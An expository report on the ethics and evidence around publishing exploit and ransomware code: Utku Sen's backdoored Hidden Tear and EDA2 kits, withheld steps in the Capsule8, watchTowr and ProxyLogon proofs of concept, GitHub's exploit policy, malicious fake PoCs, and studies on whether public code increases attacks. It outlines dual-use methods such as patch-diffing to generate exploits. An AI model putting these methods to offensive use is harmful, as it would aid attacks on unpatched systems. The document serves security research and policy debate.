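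In his second project, EDA2, Sen used sound encryption and planted the flaw elsewhere. EDA2 was a complete kit that included a control panel for the attacker's server, where all the victims' keys arrived. Sen put a backdoor in the panel so that he could enter the server of anyone who used EDA2 and take the keys.

In January 2016, victims of ransomware called Magic began asking for help online. Magic was based on EDA2, and its operators had put their control panel on a free web host. Softpedia's *EDA2 open source ransomware code used in real life attacks* reports that somebody complained to the host, which closed the account and deleted everything in it, including the keys. Complaining to the host is normally the right thing to do, but here it destroyed the only copy of the keys that Sen could reach, so he could not use his backdoor to recover them.

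Sen told Softpedia, "It should have been mistake-proof." He apologized and removed EDA2 from GitHub. According to SecurityWeek's *Malware Developers Blackmail Creator of Open-Source Ransomware*, he thought a backdoor that copied the keys to a second server would have survived the closure. In Business Insider's *A security researcher created a dangerous virus for fun*, he said he had been impatient to publish EDA2 and had not tested it extensively.

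The victims eventually got help from the criminals. Softpedia's *Security researcher claims political harassment* (2016) reports that Magic's author had kept a backup of some of the keys. Under the name jeanclaudevandan, he joined a support thread on Bleeping Computer and gave one key to a user who had lost pictures of a newborn son. He then offered to release the others if Sen took down Hidden Tear and paid him three bitcoins, then about $1,100. Lawrence Abrams, the site's founder, talked him out of the payment. Abrams had earlier urged Sen to withdraw the projects.

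Sen refused at first because he thought the demand was political. Russia and Turkey were in dispute, and he had found statements supporting Putin in the ransomware's code. He told Business Insider that he gave in after threats to attack his employer and ruin his career. He agreed to take down Hidden Tear within three days, and victims could get their keys free for 15 days. Business Insider reports that victims restored their files. The blackmailer's motives were unclear. He claimed that he wanted to protect people from free malicious tools, but Sen suspected that he sold ransomware and disliked the competition.

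Two months after Magic, the same backdoor worked because the attacker's server, unlike Magic's, was still running. Someone who appeared to be in Poland had hidden ransomware in a pirated copy of the game Far Cry Primal. Researchers recognized EDA2 and contacted Sen, who entered the server and took the keys. Softpedia's *Far Cry Primal crack distributes EDA2-based ransomware* (2016) counted 656 keys in the file Sen put online, and only three victims had paid.

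The two projects also differed in what outsiders knew. Sen had explained how he weakened Hidden Tear, which let other researchers build decryptors. Criminals could also learn from his explanation what to repair, as the researcher Yonathan Klijnsma objected in SecurityWeek. With EDA2, Sen admitted that a backdoor existed but kept its location to himself. The backdoor therefore remained usable against the Polish campaign, but victims depended on Sen hearing of their case and having time to act. Sen acknowledged a similar problem in his defence of Hidden Tear. He said that he could defeat most samples if antivirus companies asked him, but that otherwise he had to find the samples himself and sometimes could not.

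### The dispute over Sen's experiment

Klijnsma had opposed Hidden Tear from the first day and reported it to GitHub as abuse. The fullest criticism came two days after Sen agreed to the blackmailer's terms, in *Backdoored Ransomware for Educational Purposes* (MalwareTech, 2016), which makes three objections.

The first is that students had no use for a working product with a control panel. A writer can explain ransomware to non-programmers in fewer than 500 words, and a programmer who can encrypt a file already understands most of it.

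MalwareTech's second objection was that the trap caught beginners rather than established criminals, who had no reason to switch to Sen's code. The beginners got their first experience of the business and then found that researchers could undo their work. Because Sen had revealed where the weaknesses were, MalwareTech expected the beginners to keep trying until they had fixed them.

Finally, MalwareTech doubted that half of the victims would get their files back for free, even if Sen recovered every key. They would first have to find out which ransomware had hit them, which he often found hard himself, and then whom to ask for help.

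Sen's defence depends on whether his users would otherwise have bought stronger ransomware, which would have left their victims worse off. If they would have done nothing, he created victims and then rescued some of them. The evidence on the users' skill favours MalwareTech. Abrams said in SC Magazine's *New Magic ransomware abuses open source educational code* that people who used EDA2 seemed far less skilled than the developers of established ransomware such as CryptoWall, because the kit contained everything they needed. Some programs encrypted their own key or sent it to example.com, which also suggests low skill. But unskilled users might still have bought ransomware, which was already on sale to people who could not write it. Sen later claimed to have done some damage to that market, but *Hidden Tear Ransomware Still Wreaking Havoc* reports the claim without figures to support it.

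Securelist found that the early copyists had not fixed the flaw, although it warned that they could easily do so. Later copyists did fix it, and WatchGuard's *Hidden Tear* reports that Sen himself admitted attackers had changed the code to leave out his backdoor. *Hidden Tear Ransomware Still Wreaking Havoc* adds that some variants destroyed files instead of encrypting them, so no key could recover them.

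MalwareTech did not oppose all publication of such code. He limited his own demonstrations to the exact point he wanted to make and made sure that turning them into weapons would take more effort than it was worth, though he admitted that people had still done it once or twice. He tried to leave most of the work of building a weapon undone, unlike Sen, who published Hidden Tear as a nearly complete weapon and relied on a correction afterwards.

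### Copies after the withdrawal

Sen (utkusen on GitHub) kept the two project pages but removed the code. On the *eda2* page, he tells visitors that the project is abandoned and that researchers who want the code should write from a university or company address. Antazo and colleagues similarly recommend sharing such code only with credible recipients and through secure channels.

The withdrawal came too late to contain the code. A later listing of the first project's page, *hidden-tear* (utkusen, 2015), shows 452 forks, which are copies made by other GitHub users under their own accounts. Some of those copies may date from after the withdrawal and contain only the notice. Other people hosted the original code elsewhere, according to WatchGuard, and attackers kept using it. According to *Hidden Tear Ransomware Still Wreaking Havoc*, Christiaan Beek of the antivirus company McAfee reported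 that nearly 30 percent of the new ransomware the company discovered in June 2017 derived from Hidden Tear. That figure counts new programs, not victims, and Securelist had found in its own samples that there could be many variants but few infections.

Changes in extortion have since made a planted flaw in the encryption less useful. Check Point Research's *Yurei the Ghost of Open Source Ransomware* describes a group that listed its first victim in September 2025 and used another author's open-source ransomware. The program has a flaw, apparently accidental, that may let victims recover some files from backup copies that Windows keeps. But the group relies mainly on threatening to publish stolen data, and restoring the files doesn't remove that threat.

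## Withheld steps and delayed release

A reader can delete a kill switch or change a target because the author has published the whole exploit. Some authors avoid this by leaving out a step. Because the step is missing rather than disabled, the reader has to work it out or find someone else who has published it.

How long it takes to reconstruct a withheld step depends largely on what else is public. The vendor's patch changes the faulty code, the advisory usually gives the type of flaw and the affected versions, and other researchers may describe the same flaw with the missing step included. An author might explain how to crash a badge printer but not how to get past ASLR. Leaving that out no longer helps once someone else publishes a method that works on the same system.

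### Working backwards from the patch

Someone with a program's old and new versions can compare them to find out what the vendor fixed, even if the vendor has explained nothing. Suppose the badge program's patch adds a check that rejects names longer than 64 characters. An attacker who finds the check learns where the flaw is and that a longer name will probably trigger it in the old version.

In 2008 Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, automated this reasoning. They started with a program P, its patched version P′ and a rule φ that labels each run of a program as safe or unsafe. The task was to find an input x for which:

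φ(P(x)) = unsafe and φ(P′(x)) = safe

An existing comparison tool listed the checks that the patch had added. The researchers' software then worked out the conditions an input had to meet to reach a new check and fail it, and a solver (a program that finds values to fit a set of conditions) produced such an input. Finally, the researchers ran the old version on that input to see whether it misbehaved, because some differences between versions have nothing to do with security.

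The method produced exploits for five Microsoft programs, usually within a few minutes and once in under 30 seconds. For some of these flaws, the researchers knew of no published exploit. They argued that defenders should assume anyone who has a patch also has an exploit. This worried them because patches did not reach everyone at once. An earlier study had found that it took about 24 hours for 80 percent of the observed computers to check Windows Update for a new patch.

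Their definition of an exploit was loose, however, and covered any input that broke the safety rule, including one that only crashed the program. The method also needed a patch that added a check. If the museum's vendor had instead made the slot for names bigger, the software would have found no check for an input to fail.

Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that the researchers had automated only one of five steps, and the quickest one:

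1. Find the meaningful differences between the two versions.
2. Work out which inputs reach the changed code. This is the step that Brumley and colleagues automated.
3. Build a complete file or network message that gets there, which the post's author usually found hardest.
4. Gain control of the program. This was easy about half the time and otherwise often took several days.
5. Adapt the exploit to different versions of the target.

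When the post was written, skilled people already did all five steps by hand, and its author thought that somebody probably had a working exploit for a major flaw within 24 hours of the patch. AI models have since begun to do some of this work. The author did not expect vendors to solve the problem by disguising their changes, because customers already complained that patches were late and faulty, and disguise would make both problems worse. The author also expected other people to write tools to uncover the disguised changes.

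An author who wants an omission to last should therefore leave out something the patch does not show. A patch shows where the flaw is, but usually not how to get past ASLR or make an exploit reliable.

A logic bug is a mistake in a program's rules, such as accepting a request from someone who has not logged in. An attacker doesn't need to discover a memory layout to exploit one, so the author has fewer difficult steps to withhold. DEVCORE (2021), a security company that found several chains of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail server, points out that all of them were logic bugs, which people can reproduce and exploit more easily than memory corruption.

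### Capsule8 and the ASLR bypass

Capsule8's exploit for systemd-journald omitted the hash calculation for other Linux releases and a way to bypass ASLR. Brandon Edwards, Capsule8's chief scientist, told The Register that the company would explain the calculation but had not decided whether to publish the bypass. His colleague Nick Gregory said they were considering whether publishing it would lower "the bar too much for the kiddies", meaning unskilled attackers.

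The different treatment makes sense. Existing tools could do the calculation, so keeping it secret would have achieved little, but the bypass took skill that many readers lacked. Gregory was also concerned only about beginners, since an attacker who can write an ASLR bypass does not need Capsule8's.

### watchTowr's staged release

In January 2025 the security company watchTowr both withheld steps and delayed release. On January 8 Ivanti announced a flaw in Connect Secure, a product that lets employees reach their company's network from outside. The flaw let an attacker without a password run commands on the device. mnemonic's *Advisory* (2025) dates the first known attacks to mid-December 2024, several weeks before the patch.

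watchTowr found the flaw by comparing the patched and unpatched versions. Most of the differences were trivial, such as changed version numbers. But one program had grown, and it contained new error messages about values that exceeded a size limit. These pointed to the same kind of mistake as in the museum's badge program.

The company watchTowr did not think much of secrecy, but it held back the code for one exploit for about a week. In its *Do Secure-By-Design Pledges Come With Stickers?* (2025), the writers ask their dogs whether to publish the exploit, and the dogs warn them how people would react to "arming the criminals that are already armed". According to Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, watchTowr published its analysis on January 10, a walkthrough of the exploit on January 12 and the code on January 16.

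watchTowr's *Exploitation Walkthrough and Techniques* (2025) explains how the researchers gained control of the device, but leaves out certain memory addresses and the code for getting past ASLR. The company said that it had done so on purpose and would not supply them in the later release either. Tenable reports that the code came with a note calling it "broken in non-trivial ways" and warning that it would take effort to make it work.

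watchTowr calls such a program a "Detection Artifact Generator", adding that it is also known as a proof of concept, "apparently". The joke has a serious side. An attack leaves artifacts, such as log entries and changed files, and defenders who run the code on their own device can learn what to look for. But a working version would still break into someone else's device, whatever its name.

The delay gave Connect Secure customers eight days to install the patch before the code appeared. Ivanti's Policy Secure and Neurons gateways had the same flaw, but their patches were not due until January 21, five days after the code's release. Tenable reports that Ivanti had seen no attacks on either product.

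The omission probably hindered mainly beginners, because watchTowr itself expected one of the two missing parts to be easy to write. It is hard to tell how much the release helped attackers, because some had already been using the flaw for about a month by January 16, and later attacks may have had nothing to do with watchTowr's code.

### ProxyLogon

Withheld steps stayed secret for only days in March 2021, when several researchers were working on the same flaws. On March 2, Microsoft patched four flaws in Exchange and announced that a Chinese group was already using the flaws to break into mail servers. The best-known chain of these flaws, which DEVCORE had found and named ProxyLogon, let an attacker get past the login and run commands.

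The security company Praetorian built a complete exploit from Microsoft's advisory and patch. On March 8, according to Threatpost (2021), it published its method but left out critical parts to stop unsophisticated attackers from using it. According to The Record's *PoC released for Microsoft Exchange ProxyLogon vulnerabilities*, some researchers thought Praetorian had still published too much and warned that the write-up could speed up development of a working PoC.

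On March 10 Nguyen Jang, an independent researcher from Vietnam, published a PoC on GitHub that combined two of the flaws. It did not work as published. Jang told BleepingComputer that it would crash with many errors, "Just for trolling the reader" (quoted in Malwarebytes, 2021). He told Vice that he had based it on the real PoC and that it would help serious researchers (*Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on Github*).

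Experts seem to have had little trouble repairing the code. Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped WannaCry, and Daniel Card of PwnDefend told The Record that it was unusable without changes but easy to adjust. The Register called the 169-line file "something short of an actual functioning exploit". In *Quickpost*, Stevens (2021) got a ProxyLogon PoC running on a test server after changing both the code and the server's permissions.

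Another PoC appeared that weekend. Will Dormann of CERT/CC used it on his own test machine to install a web shell, a page that lets an attacker send commands to the server. He said the attack was now within reach of a "script kiddie", according to *New PoC For Microsoft Exchange Bugs Puts Attacks In Reach Of Anyone*. Stevens had less success with the new code, but information in it helped him with Jang's.

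Jang's errors and Praetorian's omissions thus protected servers only until someone else published the missing information, which happened within a week. Praetorian may also have withheld the information only temporarily. *CVE-2021-26855*, a page by Weems, Weber and Kaman on the website of Google's Project Zero, lists a repository in Praetorian's name as the PoC for the flaw.

### The removal and the protest

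GitHub removed Jang's code about six hours after he uploaded it, according to The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021). GitHub said the code broke its rules because it was a PoC for a recently disclosed flaw that attackers were exploiting.

It is unclear who decided to remove the exploit code. The Record attributes the removal to the security team at Microsoft, GitHub's owner, but GitHub's statement presents it as GitHub's own decision. Hutchins doubted that Microsoft had played any part, according to an Ars Technica extract in Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*.

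Many researchers were angry. HotHardware's *Microsoft Yanks Exchange Server Exploit Proof Of Concept Code From GitHub* reports that Dave Kennedy, founder of TrustedSec, said the removal left him speechless and that he began looking at moving away from GitHub. Critics pointed out that Microsoft had already released a patch. Some also accused GitHub of a double standard because it had hosted PoCs for patched flaws in other companies' software.

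Hutchins answered that more than 50,000 Exchange servers were still unpatched, and called the release of a "full ready to go" exploit reckless. That description fits poorly with his own statement that the code needed adjusting, though he had also said the adjustment was easy. Jang told Vice that taking the code down was fine and that he had wanted to give people a last chance to patch.

The removal did little to contain the code. Florian Roth, who wrote the Sigma rule for suspicious calculators, pointed out the next day that it was still available elsewhere. GitHub later allowed Jang and others to upload it again.

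### GitHub's policy since 2021

The proposal that drew the objections about Metasploit and automated downloads came from GitHub's chief security officer in late April 2021. In *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*, Hanley (2021) based it on a distinction between "actively harmful content" and "at-rest code" for security research. The proposal also allowed GitHub to restrict genuine research code that attackers were using.

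GitHub announced the final version of its policy on June 4 in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021). The Hacker News (2021) describes it as a direct result of the criticism, since GitHub would now take down exploits only if they were directly part of an active campaign.

Under its current policy, GitHub allows dual-use content, meaning code that serves both research and attacks, and assumes that people post it with good intentions. It bans using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by delivering malicious programs or controlling hacked computers. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may also restrict a particular copy of dual-use code to disrupt an attack that uses the site to distribute it. Visitors then usually have to log in to see the code. GitHub removes code entirely only as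 a last resort, keeps restrictions temporary where feasible, and lets the owner appeal.

Under this wording, GitHub would have struggled to justify removing Jang's code. Attackers were exploiting the flaws widely, but the reports do not describe an attack that fetched his code from GitHub. If one had, GitHub could still have removed the code altogether, because Jang had posted it as a gist, a format for sharing short pieces of code. The policy gives gists as an example of content that GitHub cannot put behind a login.

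In *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community*, Tenable welcomed the revisions but wanted GitHub to drop every provision for restricting dual-use content. Tenable feared GitHub would use these powers during widespread attacks, when defenders most need to study the code.

### What withholding costs defenders

Tenable's main complaint was that the removal put defenders at a disadvantage, because they lost a convenient place to analyse the exploit while attackers could share it on underground forums. Leaving a step out of a proof of concept can cause the same problem, because someone writing detection rules who cannot run the attack has to guess what it looks like.

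Errata Security's post describes a case from the blogger's own work writing detection rules for an intrusion-prevention system. A research group called Last Stage of Delirium had found a serious flaw in Windows and, against the custom of the time, refused to give details, so at first he could not write a rule for it. His team compared the patch with the old version, built its own PoC and used that to write the rule. Somebody still produced Blaster, a worm that spread through the same flaw in 2003. The secrecy had made extra work for his team without preventing the worm, and a smaller company might not have had anyone able to do that work.

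Supporters of withholding reply that researchers can share defences instead of exploits. Matt Graeber of the security firm Red Canary argued in CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate* that researchers should use what they learn from an exploit to recommend protective measures. watchTowr took a similar approach while it held back its code, giving the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for security problems, a safe way to identify vulnerable Ivanti devices so that response teams could warn the owners. Owners can learn from such a check whether to patch, but it does not produce the traces of a real attack, so it is not enough for people who write detection rules.

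Critics also argue that withholding is pointless once attackers have the exploit. When Jang published his code, the security company ESET had already counted at least ten groups attacking Exchange servers, according to The Record. Malwarebytes reports the counterargument that a published PoC helps criminals who have not yet built their own exploit. A Dutch non-profit's scan had found that more than 46,000 of 250,000 servers were unpatched, so these criminals would have had plenty of targets.

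Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, made a different argument for publication, that a PoC can prompt organisations to install a patch. Other analysts replied that some small organisations cannot patch quickly, however strong the incentive. An early PoC puts these organisations in more danger without speeding up their patching.

### Malicious PoCs on GitHub

Another drawback is that people who cannot get code from a researcher they trust may run a stranger's. In the days before Jang's release, several supposed ProxyLogon exploits appeared on GitHub, and The Record reported that most were trolling attempts or did not work as intended. A fake exploit may also attack whoever runs it, as the OpenSSH one did.

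In *SecurePoC*, El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2025) tried to measure how common such code is. They searched GitHub for the CVE numbers of flaws from 2016 to 2024 and downloaded the results in three rounds, one in 2022 and two in 2024. Removing duplicates left 20,423 of the 92,602 repositories (project folders).

Ordinary antivirus methods are of limited use here because a genuine exploit also does things that look malicious. The researchers therefore wrote SecurePoC, a tool that looks for parts a genuine PoC seldom needs. For example, a fixed public internet address in the code is suspicious because the exploit's author cannot know which system a tester will examine. The tool also extracts web links, compiled programs and encoded data that could hide commands.

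They got from this search to an estimate in four steps:

1. The tool managed to examine 19,761 repositories and found at least one web link or ready-built program in 4,839 of them.
2. The researchers drew a random sample of 367 flagged repositories, of which 312 contained links or programs, and checked these with VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus scanners. It raised an alarm for 101.
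3. An experienced analyst reviewed the alarms and confirmed malicious content in 33 repositories. Many of the other alarms concerned hacking tools or the exploits themselves.
4. The researchers applied the resulting rate of about 10.5 percent to all 4,839 repositories. This gave an estimate of 508 malicious ones, or about 2.5 percent of the collection.

The researchers consider this a lower bound because they left out internet addresses and encoded data and did not investigate links and programs that VirusTotal had passed. But the estimate rests on only 33 confirmed cases, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 350 to 680 repositories. They also checked 100 repositories that the tool had not flagged and found nothing malicious, but a sample that small could easily miss a rate of one or two percent.

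The study counts repositories but doesn't measure how many people they harmed. A malicious PoC does no harm if nobody runs it but may harm many people if it looks popular, and attackers know this. The security company Datadog uncovered a group it calls MUT-1244, whose GitHub accounts gave each other's malicious projects stars, the site's mark of approval. Datadog then tried SecurePoC on 49 of the group's PoCs, which hid commands in three ways, and found that SecurePoC's output would have helped an analyst spot all three.

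The numbers only partly support critics of withholding, because the researchers did not test whether people run more malicious code when trusted authors withhold theirs. Malicious PoCs also appear where genuine ones are plentiful. One of MUT-1244's malicious PoCs was a real exploit for a flaw in the Apache JServ Protocol, with a backdoor added. That flaw had the third-highest number of PoCs in the collection, so testers had many others to choose from.

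Testers can reduce the risk by using Metasploit or Exploit-DB, an archive that checks the exploits it lists, but neither covers every flaw. GitHub does not vet PoCs and rarely removes them. The researchers first reported their findings to GitHub in October 2022. When they checked the collection in March 2025, owners had taken down 7,843 repositories, and GitHub had removed five for breaking its terms.

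## Whether obstacles in public exploit code reduce attacks

None of the most closely related studies directly measures whether defanging public exploit code reduces attacks. A direct test would compare the number of attacks on many similar flaws, some with a defanged PoC and some with a complete exploit. Researchers have instead compared flaws that have public code with flaws that have none, predicted which flaws will get a working exploit, and traced which public tools attackers adopt.

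### How often exploit code appears

Most flaws never get a public exploit. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, examined 75,807 flaws over six years and looked for matching code in two common public repositories. About 4.1 percent had public exploit code within a year. Where code appeared, the median time to publication was two days, but the mean was 91 days because some came much later. Unit 42 similarly reports that most exploits come out in the first week after a patch.

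When an author releases a defanged PoC in the second week, somebody else's exploit may already be public, as happened with ProxyLogon. If nobody else writes about the flaw, the author's decision whether to defang the code matters more, because it determines what an unskilled attacker can download.

### Attacks on flaws with and without public code

Kenna Security, which helps organisations decide which flaws to fix first, commissioned a series of studies from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. One of them, *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7*, covers almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. Its records of attacks came from several sources, including the security company Fortinet, whose devices monitor the networks of many organisations.

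Public exploit code existed for 6.5 percent of the flaws, attackers exploited 3.7 percent, and 1.3 percent were in both groups. These figures imply that attackers exploited about 20 percent of the flaws with public code and 2.6 percent of the rest. Public code was neither sufficient nor necessary for an attack, since four in five flaws with code had no recorded attacks and nearly two thirds of the exploited flaws had no known public code.

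Among exploited flaws, those with public exploit code drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, and six times as many organisations detected attacks on them. Kenna concluded that publishing exploits helps attackers more than defenders.

The definition of exploit code covers both PoCs and weaponized exploits, which is the main weakness for judging defanging. A program that only crashes its target counts the same as a finished attack tool, so if crash-only programs led to few attacks, the average would not show it.

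The attack counts may also be skewed towards flaws with public code. Sensors usually depend on detection rules (signatures), which are easier to write when code is public, so attacks on other flaws may go unnoticed more often. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6* (2020) also reports that some detections come from authorised tests. Testers often use public code, so their tests would raise the counts for flaws that have it.

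### Why the comparison does not show cause

Researchers and attackers may be interested in the same flaws, since both have reason to prefer a flaw that is easy to exploit and gives control of a valuable system. Such a flaw would attract both PoCs and attacks even if no attacker ever read a PoC. Statisticians call this kind of common cause a confounder.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose there are 10,000 flaws, 1,000 of them attractive to attackers. Researchers publish PoCs for half of the attractive flaws and for one in thirty of the others. Attackers ignore the PoCs and exploit 40 percent of the attractive flaws and 1 percent of the others.

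| | Attractive flaws | Other flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a PoC | 200 of 500 attacked | 3 of 300 attacked | 203 of 800 attacked (25 percent) |
| Without a PoC | 200 of 500 attacked | 87 of 8,700 attacked | 287 of 9,200 attacked (3 percent) |

Flaws with a PoC can be eight times as likely to be attacked even when the PoCs make no difference. The ratio in Kenna's data is also about eight, so it isn't enough to show whether PoCs had an effect there.

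Kenna made one attempt to compare similar flaws, looking only at those that let an attacker run code remotely. The difference in attack activity grew from 15-fold to nearly 30-fold. But this group still includes both flaws that take an afternoon to exploit and flaws that take months.

A more careful study might compare flaws with the same CVSS score, but this would probably not remove the problem. Householder and colleagues found that a higher score only slightly raised the chance of public exploit code, and Kenna found that the pace of attacks varied little with the score. Kenna's earlier volume also found only a very weak link between how widely organisations use a product and how often attackers target it. Official severity and popularity therefore seem to explain little of why researchers and attackers are drawn to the same flaws. Ease of exploitation is a likelier explanation, but it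 is hard to measure for thousands of flaws at once.

Individual cases can give better evidence of cause, because an analyst can compare the attackers' code with the PoC, as analysts did with the Sundown exploit kit. But people write up such cases because something went wrong, so PoCs that attackers ignored don't appear in incident reports.

### Exploit code released before a patch

Kenna's studies also compare flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch with flaws whose code came out after it. This comparison is fairer in one respect, because all the flaws had public code.

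The 2020 volume tracked 473 flaws that became public in 2019 and were exploited in attacks. For about 70 percent of them, exploit code came before the first recorded attack. Attacks spread an average of 47 days earlier when the code preceded the patch. The researchers were tempted to call this cause and effect, writing that "where there's smoke there's fire, and this is smoking", but they also said that confounders needed further work. Exploit code often appears just as a patch does, and they thought the more likely reason was that everyone had realized at once that the flaw was important.

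The next volume had more data and a longer history, and the average shift grew to 98 days. Kenna tested two explanations that would have favoured early release:

- Early exploit code might make organisations patch sooner. In fact they took an average of 63 days to fix flaws whose exploit came first, against 53 days for the others.
- Early code might help defenders write signatures sooner, so that they merely notice attacks earlier. But signatures tended to appear sooner when the patch came first.

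Kenna then overstated its case by saying that it had ruled out every other explanation for the shift. It measured the spread of attacks from the date of the patch, so a slow vendor could produce the same result. Suppose attacks always begin 100 days after a flaw becomes public, whether or not anyone publishes an exploit. They would begin 100 days after a patch released on the first day, but only 10 days after a patch that took 90 days. The slower patch would also give researchers three months to publish an exploit before it came out. The shift would therefore be 90 days even if the exploit had no effect.

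For about 21 percent of the flaws in the 2020 data, the first recorded attack came before the exploit code. Some researchers may publish a PoC because attacks have already begun.

The results still count against one argument for early publication. If releasing exploits before a patch made organisations fix flaws much faster, Kenna's repair times should have shown some improvement. The comparison is less useful for assessing defanging, because it covers when authors released their code but not what they left out.

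### Crashes and functional exploits

The study most relevant to defanging is *Expected Exploitability* (2021), in which Suciu, Nelson and colleagues tried to predict which flaws would get a functional exploit, meaning one that achieves the full effect the flaw allows. They distinguish a PoC, which often only triggers the flaw, from the functional exploit that may follow.

The researchers gathered information on 103,137 flaws and found 48,709 PoCs for 21,849 of them. As evidence of functional exploits, they used commercial attack tools, records of real attacks, and the "Functional" and "High" grades that two companies had given under the older CVSS system. They then trained a neural network on the published text and code about each flaw. To make the test realistic, they had it predict the outcome for flaws that became public after those in its training data.

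The existence of a PoC was a weak guide to whether a flaw had a functional exploit, and the content of the PoC's code was a much better one. Using only this code, the program could identify half of the flaws with functional exploits, and 93 percent of the flaws it picked had one. The researchers measured features such as the code's length, the number of separate paths through it and the words it contained. A variable named "shellcode", for example, suggests that the PoC's author had begun work on what happens after the crash.

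This supports the idea that PoCs differ greatly in how close they are to a finished attack. But a PoC may be complex because the flaw is difficult, which would make a full exploit difficult too, or because the author has already done some of the difficult work. Similarly, a PoC may be simple because the author removed something to defang it, or because the flaw needs nothing more. The program predicts an outcome but doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

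Part of its success may also come from recognizing exploits that were already finished. The collection included Metasploit's exploits, which are written in the programming language Ruby. The researchers' count by language makes this visible:

| Form of the PoC | Flaws with such a PoC | Share with a functional exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 1,988 | 92 percent |
| Perl | 1,827 | 54 percent |
| Python | 1,476 | 49 percent |
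| Text without a recognized programming language | 14,325 | 47 percent |
| C | 2,034 | 30 percent |

A flaw with several PoCs can appear in more than one row. Across the whole dataset, about 31 percent of flaws had a functional exploit.

The PoCs in the text row describe how to trigger a flaw but contain no code. Those flaws went on to have functional exploits about as often as flaws with a PoC in Python. If the lack of code were a serious obstacle, one would expect a lower figure for text. But authors may write plain text mainly when a flaw is simple enough to explain in a sentence, so that leaving out the code withholds little.

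The 31 percent figure is also far above the 4.1 percent that Householder and colleagues found for public exploit code. The two studies define "exploit" differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. A company may grade an exploit as functional even if no public repository contains the code, and the "High" grade includes flaws that need no code at all.

Dates are another weakness, because Suciu and colleagues could estimate when a functional exploit first appeared for only about a tenth of the flaws that had one. PoCs were available before that date in 62 percent of cases, so in many others the PoC can't have helped. But the researchers mention earlier reports that a PoC for a 2018 Windows flaw set off attacks within two days, and that technical write-ups of a 2018 Internet Explorer flaw led directly to its use in exploit kits.

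The study is also limited to predicting whether someone will develop an exploit, not how many attacks will follow. The researchers say they did not try to assess how close existing code was to being functional, and so how much work it would take to restore it. Someone could use their methods to sort PoCs into those that only cause a crash, those with a harmless payload and those with a step missing, and then track what happened to each group. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* already treats the first PoC, the first functional exploit in a major toolkit and the first known attack as separate events, so at least some of the dates needed for such a study are available.

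### Tools that are hard to use

The best evidence that difficulty itself deters attackers comes from tools they use after breaking in. In *Advanced Pasta Threat* (2020), Paul Litvak, a researcher at Intezer, studied offensive security tools, which are programs and ready-made code that researchers publish for testers and that attackers also use. He wrote that people had argued for years about whether to publish such tools, with very little evidence on either side.

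Litvak compiled each piece of code with many different settings to produce every pattern it might leave in a finished program. He then searched for those patterns in a database of millions of malware samples, as he explains in *The OST map*. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) reports that he checked 80 projects and added 29 script-based tools from other companies' reports, which makes 109. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) instead gives the total as 129.

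Attackers ranging from small criminal gangs to government groups used public tools. The most popular tools hid code inside the memory of another program or gave the attacker remote control of a computer. But attackers rarely used tools with complex features that required a deeper understanding, even when the benefits were obvious. Litvak therefore advised researchers to make their tools more complex.

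His finding is encouraging for defanging, but it needs some caution:

- Litvak studied tools that were hard to use because of what they did. Nobody had made them hard as a safeguard, and an artificial obstacle may be easier to remove.
- His search could find copied code. A skilled group that understood a complex tool and wrote its own version would leave no match, so he may have missed the people most able to use such tools.
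- An attacker who avoids a difficult tool may choose an easier one. Litvak found that criminals seldom used public tools for stealing passwords, apparently because underground forums offered better ones. Fewer users of one tool need not mean fewer attacks.

Other evidence suggests that attackers like convenience. Sophos' *How I learned to stop worrying and love grey hat tools* says Metasploit is popular partly because it is free and comes preinstalled on Kali Linux, an operating system for testers. In 2020 Recorded Future counted more than 10,000 servers that controlled malware or attack tools. According to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*, a quarter of them ran Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, a commercial testing tool.

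Skilled attackers value convenience too, so a group's use of an easy tool does not prove that it lacks skill. Litvak told The Daily Swig that for two years Turla, a sophisticated group, had begun its attacks with Metasploit because anyone might have used it. If an attack failed, the victim would find only traces of a common tool. If public exploits were harder to use, such a group would lose some cover but could still attack.

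Obstacles would have the most effect on the least skilled of the three levels of attacker that Litvak describes. These attackers copy code they barely understand and often forget to remove text that gives them away. Litvak also suggested countering them by putting unusual values into a tool so that defenders can recognize it. Mimikatz, a tool for stealing Windows passwords, does this by creating login tickets that last ten years unless the user changes the setting.

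However, more careful attackers may switch away from a recognizable tool. BI.ZONE's *Hackers favor uncommon pentest tools over malware* (2024) found that 12 percent of the attacks in its data involved testing tools, and that attackers were replacing well-known tools with lesser-known ones such as Havoc, which security products detect less often. This is one company's data, but it is consistent with Litvak's warning that he did not have the full picture. He knew of no hard data on how much public tools help defenders.

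### Time from publication to attack

Delaying attackers helps only if defenders use the time to patch, and some attackers leave them almost no time. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, reports in *State of Application Security 2024* that on March 4, 2024, it saw an attempted attack 22 minutes after a PoC was published. The flaw was in TeamCity, which developers use to build and test software, and it let attackers bypass the login.

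Twenty-two minutes is enough time to copy a working request or feed it to an automated scanner, but hardly enough to rebuild a missing step by hand, so even a modest obstacle might have delayed this attacker. However, a flaw in a login check may need only a single request, which leaves the author little to withhold. The timing also doesn't prove that the attacker used the PoC, since someone who already had an exploit could have started at the same moment.

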